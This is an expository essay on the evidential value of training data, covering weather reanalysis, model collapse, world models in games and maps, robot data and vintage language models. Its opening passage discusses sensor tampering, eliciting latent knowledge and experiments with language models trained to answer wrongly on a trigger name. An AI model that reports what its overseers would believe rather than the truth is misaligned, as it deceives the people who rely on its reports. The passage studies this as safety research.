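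Developers could also ask about sensors that don't exist. They would place many kinds of sensor at random, train a model to predict a reading from a description of the sensor, and then request readings for places where they had installed nothing. But every description in the training set came with a real sensor. If a good predictor can infer that a described sensor isn't there, it might also infer that something odd has happened to the dataset, and predict whatever an odd dataset would contain. The right answer is also unclear. If a thief searches for sensors and tampers with all of them, the true answer to "What would a camera here have shown?" may be a picture of a diamond, because the thief would have tampered with that camera too.

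The comment proposes training on spliced recordings to deal with the first problem. A robot arm damages a microphone so that it no longer picks up footsteps, somebody replaces it, and a person then walks past. The developers join the recordings as if they came from one microphone, so a model does best by predicting what an undamaged microphone would pick up. The idea is clever, but its success would depend on whether the model generalizes to kinds of damage that nobody staged. The ARC post claims only that such remedies could fail in principle and makes no estimate of how often they would.

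The most direct remedy is to collect trusted labels for cases where the reading doesn't match the state. A vault's owners could stage thefts, leave pictures in front of the camera and label those cases "no". One such case gives the two reporters different losses. But a third reporter might still learn to predict what the people who staged the thefts would conclude, and it would be wrong about any trick they hadn't thought of.

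Two experimental papers from 2023 suggest that trusted labels on easy cases can help with harder ones. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger and colleagues built four sets of texts with several measurements attached to each. In some cases all the measurements indicated success because the outcome had happened, and in others because of tampering. Their methods for telling these cases apart beat simple baselines on most of the sets but fell short of the best achievable performance. Mallen and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A simple classifier using the models' internal states could usually recover the right answer. Their best method closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used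 to train the classifier. Both teams created the errors deliberately and used models that are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to a capable model whose errors arose in ordinary training.

Trusted labels are easiest to get where a better measurement already exists. Hospitals can compare an oximeter reading with an arterial blood sample, and a manufacturer would learn more about the oximeter's error from a few hundred such pairs from people with dark skin than from millions more oximeter readings. Where no better measurement exists, developers have to rely on the judgement of people who may have no more information about the quantity than the sensor provides.

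## How training data differ from observation of nature

Scientists usually give a theory more credit for predicting new observations than for fitting old ones, because a flexible enough theory can fit almost anything after the fact. Some people argue similarly that a machine learning model's success on its training set is weaker evidence about nature than a theory's success on new observations.

Developers have a partial answer. They hold back some of the records during training and test the model on those, which shows whether it has learned a pattern or only memorized cases. But the held-back records came through the same observation process as the rest. In the pneumonia study, a test of this kind would have given no warning of the drop in Indiana. The argument therefore depends on how the observation process behind a training set compares with the one behind a scientist's observations.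 It has four premises:

1. People chose or wrote the data for purposes of their own.
2. The learner usually can't act on the source of the data to see what happens.
3. Many recorded "observations" are partly the output of earlier models.
4. Newer data contain the output of learned systems.

All four are true of a lot of training data. It is less obvious that they make the evidence weaker.

### Records made for a purpose

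The contents of a chemistry database depend heavily on why people built it, unlike natural facts such as the melting point of lead, which don't depend on anyone's purposes. Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka (2025), in *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science*, describe MP-20, a collection of crystal structures used with models that propose new materials. Its crystals have at most 20 atoms in the repeating unit, which keeps the computing manageable. A model can do very well on MP-20 and fail completely on larger structures. They also note that a few types of reaction dominate the organic chemistry in patents. That is unsurprising, since a chemist who files a patent wants to protect a product and has no reason to try every reaction equally often.

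Game records also reflect people's purposes. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained models on chess games written as lists of moves. Strong players avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so their games give a model little basis for telling the two apart. The researchers' decision to remove games longer than 150 moves also affected the models, many of which suddenly became unreliable once a game passed that length.

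Some people write to mislead, and may even plant text to influence the models trained on it, whereas natural processes such as the melting of lead involve no intent to deceive.

Data recorded for a purpose can still be informative. A line in a reference book saying that lead melts at about 327 °C summarizes many thermometer readings, and its author deliberately left out the faulty ones. A model that learns from the book gets a better value than one that learns from a few raw readings. Laboratory experiments also produce some of the most purposeful records that anyone makes, and a carefully designed experiment provides better evidence than a casual glance.

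The purpose causes trouble when it excludes cases that matter to the question, which is the selection problem again. The premise is true, but it gives no general reason to rank training data below other observations.

### Watching and acting

Many scientists can change something and observe the result, but a model trained on records has to learn from changes that other people made for their own reasons.

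Suppose half the patients with some infection are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. It lowers the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Because most of the treated patients are severely ill, 25% of treated patients die, compared with 16% of untreated patients. A model trained on records that omit severity will correctly predict a higher death rate among patients who got the drug. But 17.5% of all patients would die if everyone got the drug, compared with 25% if nobody did.

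Statisticians write p(y | x) for the probability of y among cases where x was observed, and p(y | do(x)) for the probability of y if someone causes x. In this example the two differ because severity affects both the treatment and the outcome. If the records include severity, a model can compare similar patients and get the right answer without any intervention. If they don't, more records of the same kind won't fix the error, but a trial that assigns the drug at random will.

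Acting on a system also produces situations that would otherwise be rare. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses taxi routes to show what a model may miss without seeing such situations. The researchers built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides and turned routes into lists of directions, such as "north" and "east". They then trained models to predict the next direction without showing them the map.

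There were three sets of routes. The first contained the shortest paths between pairs of points. The second contained paths that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks through the city. After training, each model had to produce routes between pairs of points that had not appeared together in its training data.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal next turns | Compression score | Valid trips with 10% detours |
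|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | about 100% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with "traffic" | 31 million | about 100% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | about 100% | 0.50 | 100% |

The compression score tests whether a model gives the same possible continuations for two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination. A model with the true map would score 1. For the detours, the researchers replaced one direction in ten with another legal turn chosen at random and checked whether the model still reached the destination.

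The three models look equally good on the usual test, which checks whether the next turn they predict is legal. Vafa and colleagues use an invented game to explain why this test is weak. Players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

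Even the model trained on random walks did not recover the whole map. When the team drew the streets implied by the model's directions, some ran in impossible directions and others passed over the streets between them. The team also drew a map from correct routes after adding errors at the model's error rate, and that map looked much more like Manhattan. Scattered errors therefore don't explain the model's map.

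These results fit the idea that varied behaviour reveals more of the world, but the training sets and models also differed in size. The random-walk set had 39 times as much text as the shortest-path set, and its model had 1.5 billion parameters instead of 89 million. A larger model and more data of the same narrow kind were evidently not enough, because the "traffic" model also had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 14 times as much text as the shortest-path model, yet it did no better on compression or detours. The random-walk set still had three times as much text as the "traffic" set, but that difference seems too small to account for such a large gap in results.

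Changing the training method hasn't helped much either. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on shortest paths to predict up to eight directions ahead, and added a penalty that kept the models' internal states consistent from step to step. The compression score rose from 0.108 to 0.143, and the share of valid trips when one direction in a hundred was replaced rose from 69% to 73%. But on one measure, the models became slightly worse at telling different corners apart.

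### Othello and chess

Othello is a board game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) made it a standard test of whether models trained only on lists of moves come to represent the board. One model learned from about 140,000 real games, the other from millions of games of random legal moves. Vafa and colleagues later tested both models on compression, which measures whether a model treats move sequences that lead to the same position as equivalent. The model trained on real games scored 0.00 and the one trained on random games scored 0.98. When one move in ten was replaced at random, the model trained on real games finished 5% of its games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the other.

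As with the taxis, the random set was far larger. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on different numbers of real and random games. With 20,000 games each, the models trained on real games chose an illegal move 5 to 20% of the time, compared with 24 to 42% for those trained on random games. With all the available random games, the error rate fell below 0.1%. Much of the earlier advantage of random games could therefore have come from their number. But Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on games like those it had learned from, and real games are more predictable, which makes it easier to name a legal move without tracking the board. Their results don't show how models trained on real games would compare with those trained on random games after a detour.

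Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments come closer to such a comparison. Their models, with 86 million parameters each, played against a program that chose legal moves designed to draw an illegal reply. One of their better models had learned from 16 million human games on the website Lichess. Against this model, the program succeeded in about 39% of attempts that started from openings in the model's training data, and in 86% of those that started after 60 random legal moves. The model had looked sounder than it was because its own good moves kept most games in positions similar to those it had trained on.

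Random games didn't solve the problem in chess, though. A model trained on 10 million of them gave an illegal reply in 97% of attempts, even from openings taken from its training data. When both training sets had 500,000 games, neither type of game was consistently better for training. Against an opponent who moved at random, the model trained on strong players' games made an illegal move in 82% of games, compared with 95% for the model trained on random ones. When the opponent played the moves the model rated most likely, the figures were 51% and 42%. Chess has many more kinds of position than Othello, so a limited number of random games may include too few examples of each.

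All of these models are small by current standards, and a much larger one might recover more of the board from the same games. The range of recorded behaviour and the amount of data at each point in that range both matter.

The experiments also weaken the premise they seem to support, because none of the models acted on anything. The taxi model that coped with detours and the one that didn't both learned from fixed files. A learner can benefit from a wide enough range of recorded actions without taking any itself. Astronomy is likewise a science of nature even though astronomers can't move the stars. But a learner that doesn't act can't control which situations the records include. Taxi drivers don't take random routes through Manhattan, so the most useful set of routes, which was random, existed only because researchers made it.

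### Weather records and the models inside them

Nobody has measured the temperature at every point in the atmosphere. Weather stations are sparse over the oceans, and satellites measure radiation, from which meteorologists infer temperature and humidity. To estimate past weather everywhere, they use *reanalysis*, which runs one forecasting system over decades of old measurements. The best-known reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It gives hourly estimates back to 1940 on a grid with points about 31 km apart.

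ERA5 moves through the past in 12-hour windows. In each window, the system goes through these steps:

1. A physical model of the atmosphere makes a short forecast from the previous window's result.
2. The system gathers the measurements that stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites made during the window.
3. It calculates what each instrument would have read if the forecast were right.
4. It adjusts the weather at the start of the window until the model's run agrees as well as possible with both the forecast and the measurements.
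5. The adjusted run becomes the record, and the next forecast starts from it.

For a single quantity x, such as the temperature at one place, "as well as possible" means choosing the x that minimizes

(x − x_f)²/σ_f² + Σ (yᵢ − hᵢ(x))²/σᵢ², summed over the measurements.

Here x_f is the forecast, yᵢ is what instrument i recorded, and hᵢ(x) is what it would have recorded if the true value were x. The σ terms are the typical errors of the forecast and the instruments. The real calculation handles millions of quantities at once and allows for correlations between their errors. If the forecast is 10° with a typical error of 1°, and one thermometer reads 12° with a typical error of 0.5°, the best estimate is 11.6°, four-fifths of the way from the forecast to the reading. Where no measurement is nearby, the estimate stays close to the forecast.

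A system trained on ERA5 therefore learns from a mixture of measurement and physics. *Learning from nature* (2025) explains that the physical model fills the gaps between observations, and that systems trained on the result learn the physical relationships in it. They also learn its faults. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which describes a system for forecasts several weeks ahead, notes that ERA5 has a known temperature bias in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006. ERA5 also relies on an older version of ECMWF's physical model, whereas the centre's current operational estimates come from a newer version with grid points 9 km apart. Training a system on one product and starting its forecasts from the other creates a distribution shift. To address this, the last stage of training for AIFS-SUBS included recent operational estimates.

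ERA5's rainfall is even closer to pure model output, because most of it comes from the short forecasts. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) replaced it with satellite estimates when training AIFS, ECMWF's learned system. But the microwave readings used in those estimates are unusable over frozen surfaces, so the paper evaluated its forecasts only between 60° south and 60° north.

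Band gaps in materials science are a similar case. A band gap is the energy an electron needs to move freely in a material, and it is easier to compute than to measure. The most common method of computing it gives values that are systematically too low. Alampara and colleagues point out that a model trained on these values learns to reproduce the underestimate, and can score very well when tested on other computed values while being wrong about real materials.

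A test can miss a fault that a model inherited from its training data if the test data are of the same kind. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares two ways of improving a forecast's starting point. One fits it to measurements, and the other fits it directly to 1% of ERA5's grid points. The second had lower errors for most variables, but according to the paper, scoring the forecasts against ERA5 gave it an advantage.

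### Why a model in the data can help

Blending a measurement with a model's forecast can give a more accurate estimate than the measurement alone, because the forecast adds information. In the temperature example, the thermometer's typical error was 0.5°, while the blended estimate's is about 0.45°. This holds if the errors are independent and the system has judged their sizes correctly.

A learned system can even forecast better than the physical model that helped to make its training data. Suppose that the physical model drifts 1° too warm in every window, and that the measurements remove 80% of the accumulated error each time. The record settles at 0.25° too warm, because each window's drift raises the error to 1.25° and the measurements leave a fifth of that. Run forward for ten windows without new measurements, the physical model would drift another 10°. A system trained to predict each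 record from the one before it learns from data with most of the drift removed, so its forecasts stay about 0.25° too warm. Where there are no measurements to correct the drift, the learned system inherits all of it.

This invented case is much simpler than the atmosphere, but it is consistent with the results of real forecasting systems. According to *DAWP* (2025), Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, two early learned systems trained on reanalysis, were about as accurate as ECMWF's physical forecasts. Later learned systems have often done better than physical models while using far less computing power.

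Some researchers would still prefer to remove the physical model from the data. Aardvark, a system developed mainly at the University of Cambridge and published in 2025, starts from raw observations. But according to *Multimodal Spatiotemporal Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Latent Video Flow-matching* (2026), Aardvark's first stage converts them into a grid of 24 ERA5 variables, so reanalysis still defines what the system is meant to recover.

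ECMWF's GraphDOP goes further by learning to predict future readings from past readings by satellites and other instruments, with no reanalysis and no physical equations. The original paper, *GraphDOP* (2024), presented forecasts up to five days ahead and argued that the system had learned a consistent picture of the atmosphere, ocean and ice, citing a sudden Arctic freeze and Hurricane Ian as evidence. In slides, ECMWF (2025) reported that this approach still had "many deficiencies" compared with its established systems, though it performed about as well on some surface measures.

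The gap has since narrowed, but it hasn't closed everywhere. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) introduces ObsCast, a regional system from Microsoft that learns only from observations and is competitive with operational physical forecasts. The paper says that other observation-only systems still do significantly worse than physical models. Google's *WeatherNext 3* (2026) combines reanalysis-style data with direct training on high-quality observations. It beats both its predecessor and ECMWF's learned ensemble on the vast majority of measures, and its developers attribute part of the improvement, especially for rain, to the observations.

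Raw observations have problems that reanalysis was designed to handle. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) lists sparse coverage, uneven quality, and forecasts that could suffer whenever an instrument fails or is recalibrated. The best forecasts currently seem to come from using both raw observations and reanalysis, so the share of a dataset that came from a model is a poor guide to its quality. It matters more whether new measurements keep correcting the model.

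### Copies of copies

The last premise is that learned systems produce some of the training data for later systems. This can lead to *model collapse*, a gradual loss of accuracy and variety when models train on the output of earlier models. A small example shows how this can happen even if every model fits its data perfectly.

A model trained on 100 medical records, one of which mentions a rare disease, learns that the disease appears in 1% of records. If it writes 100 new records, the chance that none mentions the disease is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, a second model trained only on the new records gives the disease a probability of zero, and so does every later model trained the same way. When the process is repeated from the start, the disease sometimes becomes more common by chance. Its average share over many runs stays at 1%, but each run tends to lose variety until all its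 records are alike.

Numerical estimates also get worse. Suppose each model learns the average of some quantity from n records, and that individual records have variance σ². The first model trains on real records, so the variance of its estimate is σ²/n. The second trains on n records scattered around the first model's estimate, which adds another σ²/n. After k models, the variance is

k × σ²/n,

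which grows without limit.

Now suppose nobody deletes the old records, and each model trains on everything so far. The second model's training set is half real and half new, so the fresh error counts for only half as much and adds a quarter of the variance. The third adds a ninth, and so on. After k models, the variance is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) × σ²/n.

If each generation's records are added to the earlier ones, the error variance never exceeds about 1.64 times its original value, σ²/n. After 100 models, it is 1.63 times the original, although real records make up only 1% of the total. If each generation's records replace the last, the error variance after 100 models is 100 times the original.

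Experiments have found both patterns. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later version on text generated by the one before. Later versions got worse, and one continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits. The models degraded much less when the team kept a tenth of the original text in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the data with adding to it, using models of text, molecules and images. Errors grew when they replaced the data and stayed roughly stable when they added to it. They also proved, for linear regression, a limit of the kind derived above.

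Adding to the data is the more realistic assumption, since the old internet remains available when new models are released. This makes the more alarming predictions about collapse unlikely. But old records can't help with new subjects. If a disease first appears next year, there will be no earlier human writing about it, and a model might learn about it largely from summaries that other models wrote. Fresh human records would help here even if they were a minority. If a tenth of each generation's records are new and real, the variance in the example above levels off at about 5.3 × σ²/n, because each round carries over only 81% of the previous variance. ERA5 avoids drifting away from the real weather for the same reason. Each of its windows starts from the output of the previous one but also includes new measurements.

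People also choose which model outputs to keep, and the effect on the next model depends on how they choose. A programmer who publishes only the generated code that runs adds information that the model did not supply about which code works. Someone who publishes whatever sounds most impressive adds information about taste.

### What a scientist can do about a doubt

The main objection to this argument is that scientific data have the same faults. Catalogues of distant galaxies favour bright ones because faint ones are harder to detect. The detectors at the Large Hadron Collider discard all but a tiny fraction of particle collisions within moments, using rules that physicists wrote with their theories in mind. Meteorologists study the climate with ERA5, a dataset that combines observations with the output of a weather model. If training data are weak evidence because people selected them,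 recorded them with imperfect instruments and processed them with models, so are most of the data in physics.

The usual reply is that a scientist can settle a doubt by making a new observation. Physicists who suspect that a detector's rules exclude something can change the rules and run it again. Regnault could compare two thermometers by putting them in the same bath. This ability is more useful than a larger set of existing records, because a scientist can choose an observation for which competing explanations predict different results. In the earlier orbit example, releasing the planet from rest was such an observation. A fixed training set contains one only if somebody happened to record it.

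The detour tests on the taxi models illustrate the difference. Testing on ordinary held-back routes could not distinguish a model that had learned much of the map from one that had learned very little. Once Vafa and colleagues doubted that test, they could design a new one on which the two kinds of model would behave differently.

The reply is persuasive, but it doesn't separate science neatly from machine learning. Historians can't rerun the past, and an astronomer who doubts a reading from a supernova may have to wait for another one. Developers can get more data from the world, as the team that gave AIFS satellite rainfall did. They can also withhold data to see what depends on it. *A comparison of observing system experiments* (2026) removed whole classes of measurement, such as all microwave readings from satellites, and compared the effects on ECMWF's physical and learned forecasts.

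Fitting a fixed dataset is weaker evidence that a model is right than passing tests that somebody chose after seeing where it might be wrong. This applies equally to a scientist who never goes back to the laboratory. A trained model usually depends on its developers to go back and collect new data.

### Robots that make their own data

Robots seem well placed to close this gap because they can act and record what happens. In robotics, a *world model* is a system that predicts what a robot will observe after a given action. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, note that ordinary video is abundant but doesn't record actions. Some developers therefore train models to infer a hidden "action" that would explain the change from one frame to the next. Others use robot recordings, which are much scarcer and often show an expert succeeding at a task.

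Expert demonstrations teach a world model little about the effects of actions. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* that models trained on such demonstrations tend to ignore the commanded action and predict success whatever the robot does. This happens because an expert nearly always does the same thing in the same situation, so a model can predict the next frame without using the action.

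Bateman and colleagues measure how much a model's predictions improve when it receives the action. They prove that, for a given mix of states and actions, this improvement can't exceed

I(A; S′ | S),

the information that the action A carries about the next state S′ once the current state S is known. Suppose a robot can push a block left or right, with different results. If it does each half the time, the action carries 1 bit of information. If an expert pushes left 99% of the time, it carries only 0.08 bits, so a model gains very little in training by using the action.

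The proof applies to predictions about the same mix of actions as in the training data. It doesn't rule out a model that learns from experts and still predicts unusual actions correctly, but that would depend on the model's inductive bias, since getting those predictions right barely improves its fit to the training data.

The team then had a simulated robot seek out actions whose effects its existing data explained poorly. The robot's task was to push a T-shaped block across a table. A model trained on 3,000 demonstrations and 500 of these episodes predicted the movements of the robot's tip about as well as one trained on 300,000 demonstrations. But when the robot was deliberately pushing the block away from its target, the model trained on 300,000 demonstrations still did better on a combined score for the tip and the block.

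It is also unclear which part of the method produced the improvement. The robot received one reward for informative actions and another for visiting unfamiliar states. On the main test, removing the reward for informative actions left the combined score unchanged at 0.344, compared with 0.203 for the 3,000 demonstrations alone. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for collecting different data than for the particular theory of how to choose them.

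A simpler task in the same paper shows that random action isn't always enough. In a small world of four rooms, random moves produced the best data when the robot also started from random places, but most of that advantage disappeared when it always started from the same place. A physical robot can't jump to a random state, so it has to reach unusual situations through its own actions.

Other groups have found similar results. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compares two models trained on the same 200 demonstrations plus 1,000 further attempts each. One model's attempts came from an earlier, more varied version of a robot's control program, and the other's came from the final version. The first model had lower prediction errors on both tasks and at every time horizon tested. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) also identifies expert-only demonstrations as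 a significant source of invented outcomes.

Real robots have produced smaller but useful gains. In *PlayPolicy* (2026), a robot that rotates objects collected its own data by playing with them. The model's error in predicting rotation 50 steps ahead fell from 35.0° with about half an hour of play to 28.4° with five hours. Assuming the object would stay still gave an error of 38.6°. Most of the improvement came in the first two hours. *PlayWorld* (2026) found that the visual quality of predictions kept improving up to 30 hours of play, and that more varied objects helped with unfamiliar ones.

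Unlike a fixed archive, the data these systems learn from change as they act. But the systems still learn about only a narrow part of the world. A robot that spends five hours turning objects in its hand can learn how objects turn, but people chose the hand, the objects and the camera. Similarly, a system that learns by running computer code can find out quickly and reliably whether a program works, but not whether a drug does. Acting also does not repair a faulty sensor. If a robot's only source of data is a camera that makes distant objects look closer, then however much it experiments, it will learn to predict the distorted picture.

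## Language models trained on part of the written record

Researchers can test how training text affects a language model, much as weather researchers remove a class of measurements to see which forecasts get worse. They leave out everything written after a certain date, or everything about a certain subject, and train a new model on the rest. Every language model has a *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its developers intended to include no text. A *vintage language model* is trained only on text from before a chosen historical date, so its cutoff is decades or centuries in the past.

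Asking a modern chatbot to write as if it were 1913 differs from training a model only on text written before 1914. The chatbot learned from accounts of the First World War, so if it seems to foresee the war, that may only be hindsight. The model trained on earlier text doesn't have this hindsight, provided no later text got into its training data.

### Building a model that stops in 1913

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English dating from 1700 to 1913. Almost all of this text came from scanned books in Harvard's library. The rest came from sources such as parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

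Optical character recognition (OCR) programs turn images of old pages into text. The team kept only Harvard books with high OCR accuracy scores and rejoined words that the program had split. Scans of old books also contain newer text, such as library stamps, donors' names and website addresses. The team wrote rules to delete these additions, along with some publishing details and editors' credits.

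Even the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can carry modern information. The usual method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units, so common words become single tokens. A tokenizer fitted to the modern web would probably have a token for "website" but break up words that were common in 1850. Luo and colleagues fitted their own, with 32,000 tokens, to the historical text.

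A model trained only to continue text is poor at answering questions. Developers usually fix this by training it further on instructions paired with good responses. People or modern language models normally write these pairs, which would bring modern facts and phrasing into a vintage model. Luo and colleagues therefore built each response from a passage p written before the cutoff, and accepted a response y only if

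words(y) ⊆ V(p) ∪ A.

V(p) is the set of words in the passage, and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the". Any number in the response also had to appear in the passage. The rule made some allowance for inflections and scanning errors. Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote instructions for 1,000 of these responses, and people checked them for later knowledge. The team then trained a version of TypewriterLM to write instructions, which produced 287,860 more instruction-response pairs.

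This rule excludes the word "television" but not every modern idea, because old words can express new thoughts. Modern language models also filtered the pairs for quality, so present-day taste had some influence on what the model learned.

### Testing the cutoff

To check the cutoff, Luo and colleagues took 2,344 dated events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. Their first test measures *surprise*, or how improbable a model finds a description of an event together with its year:

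surprise = −log₂ q(description and year) / length in bytes.

The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte on descriptions of events up to its cutoff and 1.604 on descriptions of later events. For 100-letter descriptions, the difference is about 37 bits, so the model would give the description of a later event a probability about 130 billion times smaller.

Some of this difference comes from new words rather than unfamiliar events. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and compared old and new vocabulary in matching sentences. The largest model's surprisal was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for words from after 1918 than for words of the period, while modern Polish models showed no such gap. A vintage model might therefore assign a low probability to a description because of one unfamiliar word, even if the event itself was quite predictable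 from older text.

The two averages also cover different events, which alone can produce a gap. Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff, had an even larger relative increase in surprise after its cutoff, though only 38 events were that recent. The results by decade are better evidence. Llama's surprise stayed roughly flat over the centuries, while the vintage models' surprise rose around their cutoffs.

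In the second test, a model read a description of an event and had to say when it happened and what it was. Luo and colleagues used only the 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could date and describe correctly, so the test favours events that are well known today. Gemini also graded the answers. The strict rule required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed rule required only the extra information.

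The version of TypewriterLM trained on the larger set of instructions passed the strict test for 6.2% of the 576 earlier events and 0.1% of the 1,168 later ones. Under the relaxed rule, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. Because the model recalled so little from before 1913, its low scores for later events are limited evidence that the training text excludes later history. If it had known later events as well as earlier ones, it would have passed the strict test on about 72 of them, instead of about one. By this rough comparison, the training text contains some later history, but very little.

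Luo and colleagues traced part of the leakage of later text to how catalogues date serials. A catalogue may list a journal under the year it began, so later volumes pass a filter based on that year. TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the year of Czechoslovakia's founding, probably because of a late volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the likely source was the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

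Searching the text for later dates helps, but it causes false alarms. Kocur found a loan made in 1908 with repayments running until 1968, and an encyclopedia in which OCR had turned 1289 into 1989. He also found 13 scans from collections of modern books still in copyright, none of which could be identified from the dates in the archive's catalogue.

### Talkie and its twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger vintage model. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its training data covers a wider range of sources than TypewriterLM's, including newspapers, patents and case law.

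The team also trained a second model on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text. It had the same design and used the same amount of computing, so comparing the two models comes close to isolating the effect of the data. The modern model scored better on average in standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic, so these abilities don't seem to depend much on modern text.

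Scanning errors could explain some of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, models trained on raw OCR text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer OCR systems make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts into old documents.

Given a few examples, vintage models sometimes wrote correct programs in Python, a modern programming language missing from their training data. They did far worse than models trained on the web, and every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, Talkie turned a program for encoding a message into one for decoding it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

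Later text has also leaked into Talkie's training data. When asked about the US president in 1936, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. Roosevelt was already governor of New York by 1930, so the model could have guessed his name, but it could hardly have guessed the laws. A caption in the announcement attributes this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model, while the main text attributes it to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version. According to the announcement, the larger model has some details of the Second World War and its aftermath, including the division of Germany.

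Levine and colleagues had removed documents that contained modern phrases, and they blame the leak on gaps in that filter. The conversational version of Talkie still scored 0.0% on later events in Luo's recall test under the strict rule, so a score near zero in that test doesn't show that a training set is free of modern text.

### Representing the past

Vintage models ought to be good at representing the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Most questions specify a point of view as well as a date. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would have judged the importance of the British official Thomas Macaulay to Western education in India. The real answer, from a book by Baman Das Basu, credits Indians, while one of the wrong answers, from an 1882 government report, credits Macaulay.

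Underwood and colleagues scored models in two ways. In the likelihood test, they checked whether a model gave the real answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. In the free-answer test, the model wrote its own answer, and a modern language model compared it with real and false ones.

| Test | Model | Filling gaps in text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
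| Likelihood | Talkie | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Likelihood | Talkie's web twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Free answers | Talkie, conversational version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Free answers | GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie beat its twin on every type of question in the likelihood test. Because the two share a design, the training data are the likely explanation, but it is less clear what Talkie gained from them. Many answers were long enough for their style to affect the result, and a model trained on the web may rate a wrong answer as more likely simply because it sounds modern. Talkie may also have been trained on some of the books used to create the questions. Underwood and colleagues began by sampling the same Harvard collection that TypewriterLM used, and Talkie's developers drew on the work of the group that released the collection. Underwood's team checked four modern models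 for memorized text but did not check Talkie.

GPT-6 Astra did far better than Talkie on free answers. The two models differ in size and training methods as well as data, so this result is weak evidence about the value of old text. It does show that a model can imitate a period even if its training data isn't limited to that period. A program trained to date texts placed Astra's answers an average of 4 years later than the period requested, compared with 12.6 years for Talkie's. But modern models still tend towards caricature. They put "thee" and "thou" into novels where nobody would have said them, and make female characters too pious. Real passages would have scored about 90 on the writing questions, compared with Astra's 71.4.

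### Whose 1913?

TypewriterLM got 97.7% of its tokens from Harvard's digitized books, which lean towards American publishers, so its picture of 1913 comes largely from what Harvard's libraries held. Old Bailey trial records contain the words of many people who never wrote a book, but they supply only 0.07% of the text. Underwood and colleagues note that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites. A farm labourer who never published anything would appear in such a corpus mainly through other people's descriptions of him.

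A text reaches the training set only if someone publishes it and preserves a copy, a library acquires and scans it, and the scan is readable. Small disadvantages at each stage multiply. If a cheap pamphlet is half as likely as a bound book to survive, half as likely to enter the library, and half as likely to produce a readable scan, it has one-eighth of the book's chance of reaching the model.

Access to archives also affects what a model learns from. According to Kocur, the Polish National Library holds the best press of the period, but its server refused requests for the text when he built his collection in the summer of 2026. The text later became available without a login, but by then the models had already learned from what other libraries had scanned.

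A training cutoff is the last year the text covers, and most of the text may be older. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from the nineteenth century, and its definitions reflect this mix of periods. It described a train as a set of cars pulled by a locomotive, but a coach as a vehicle pulled by two horses. When Luo and colleagues asked about "matches", it described the act of matching things and did not mention the matches used to light fires.

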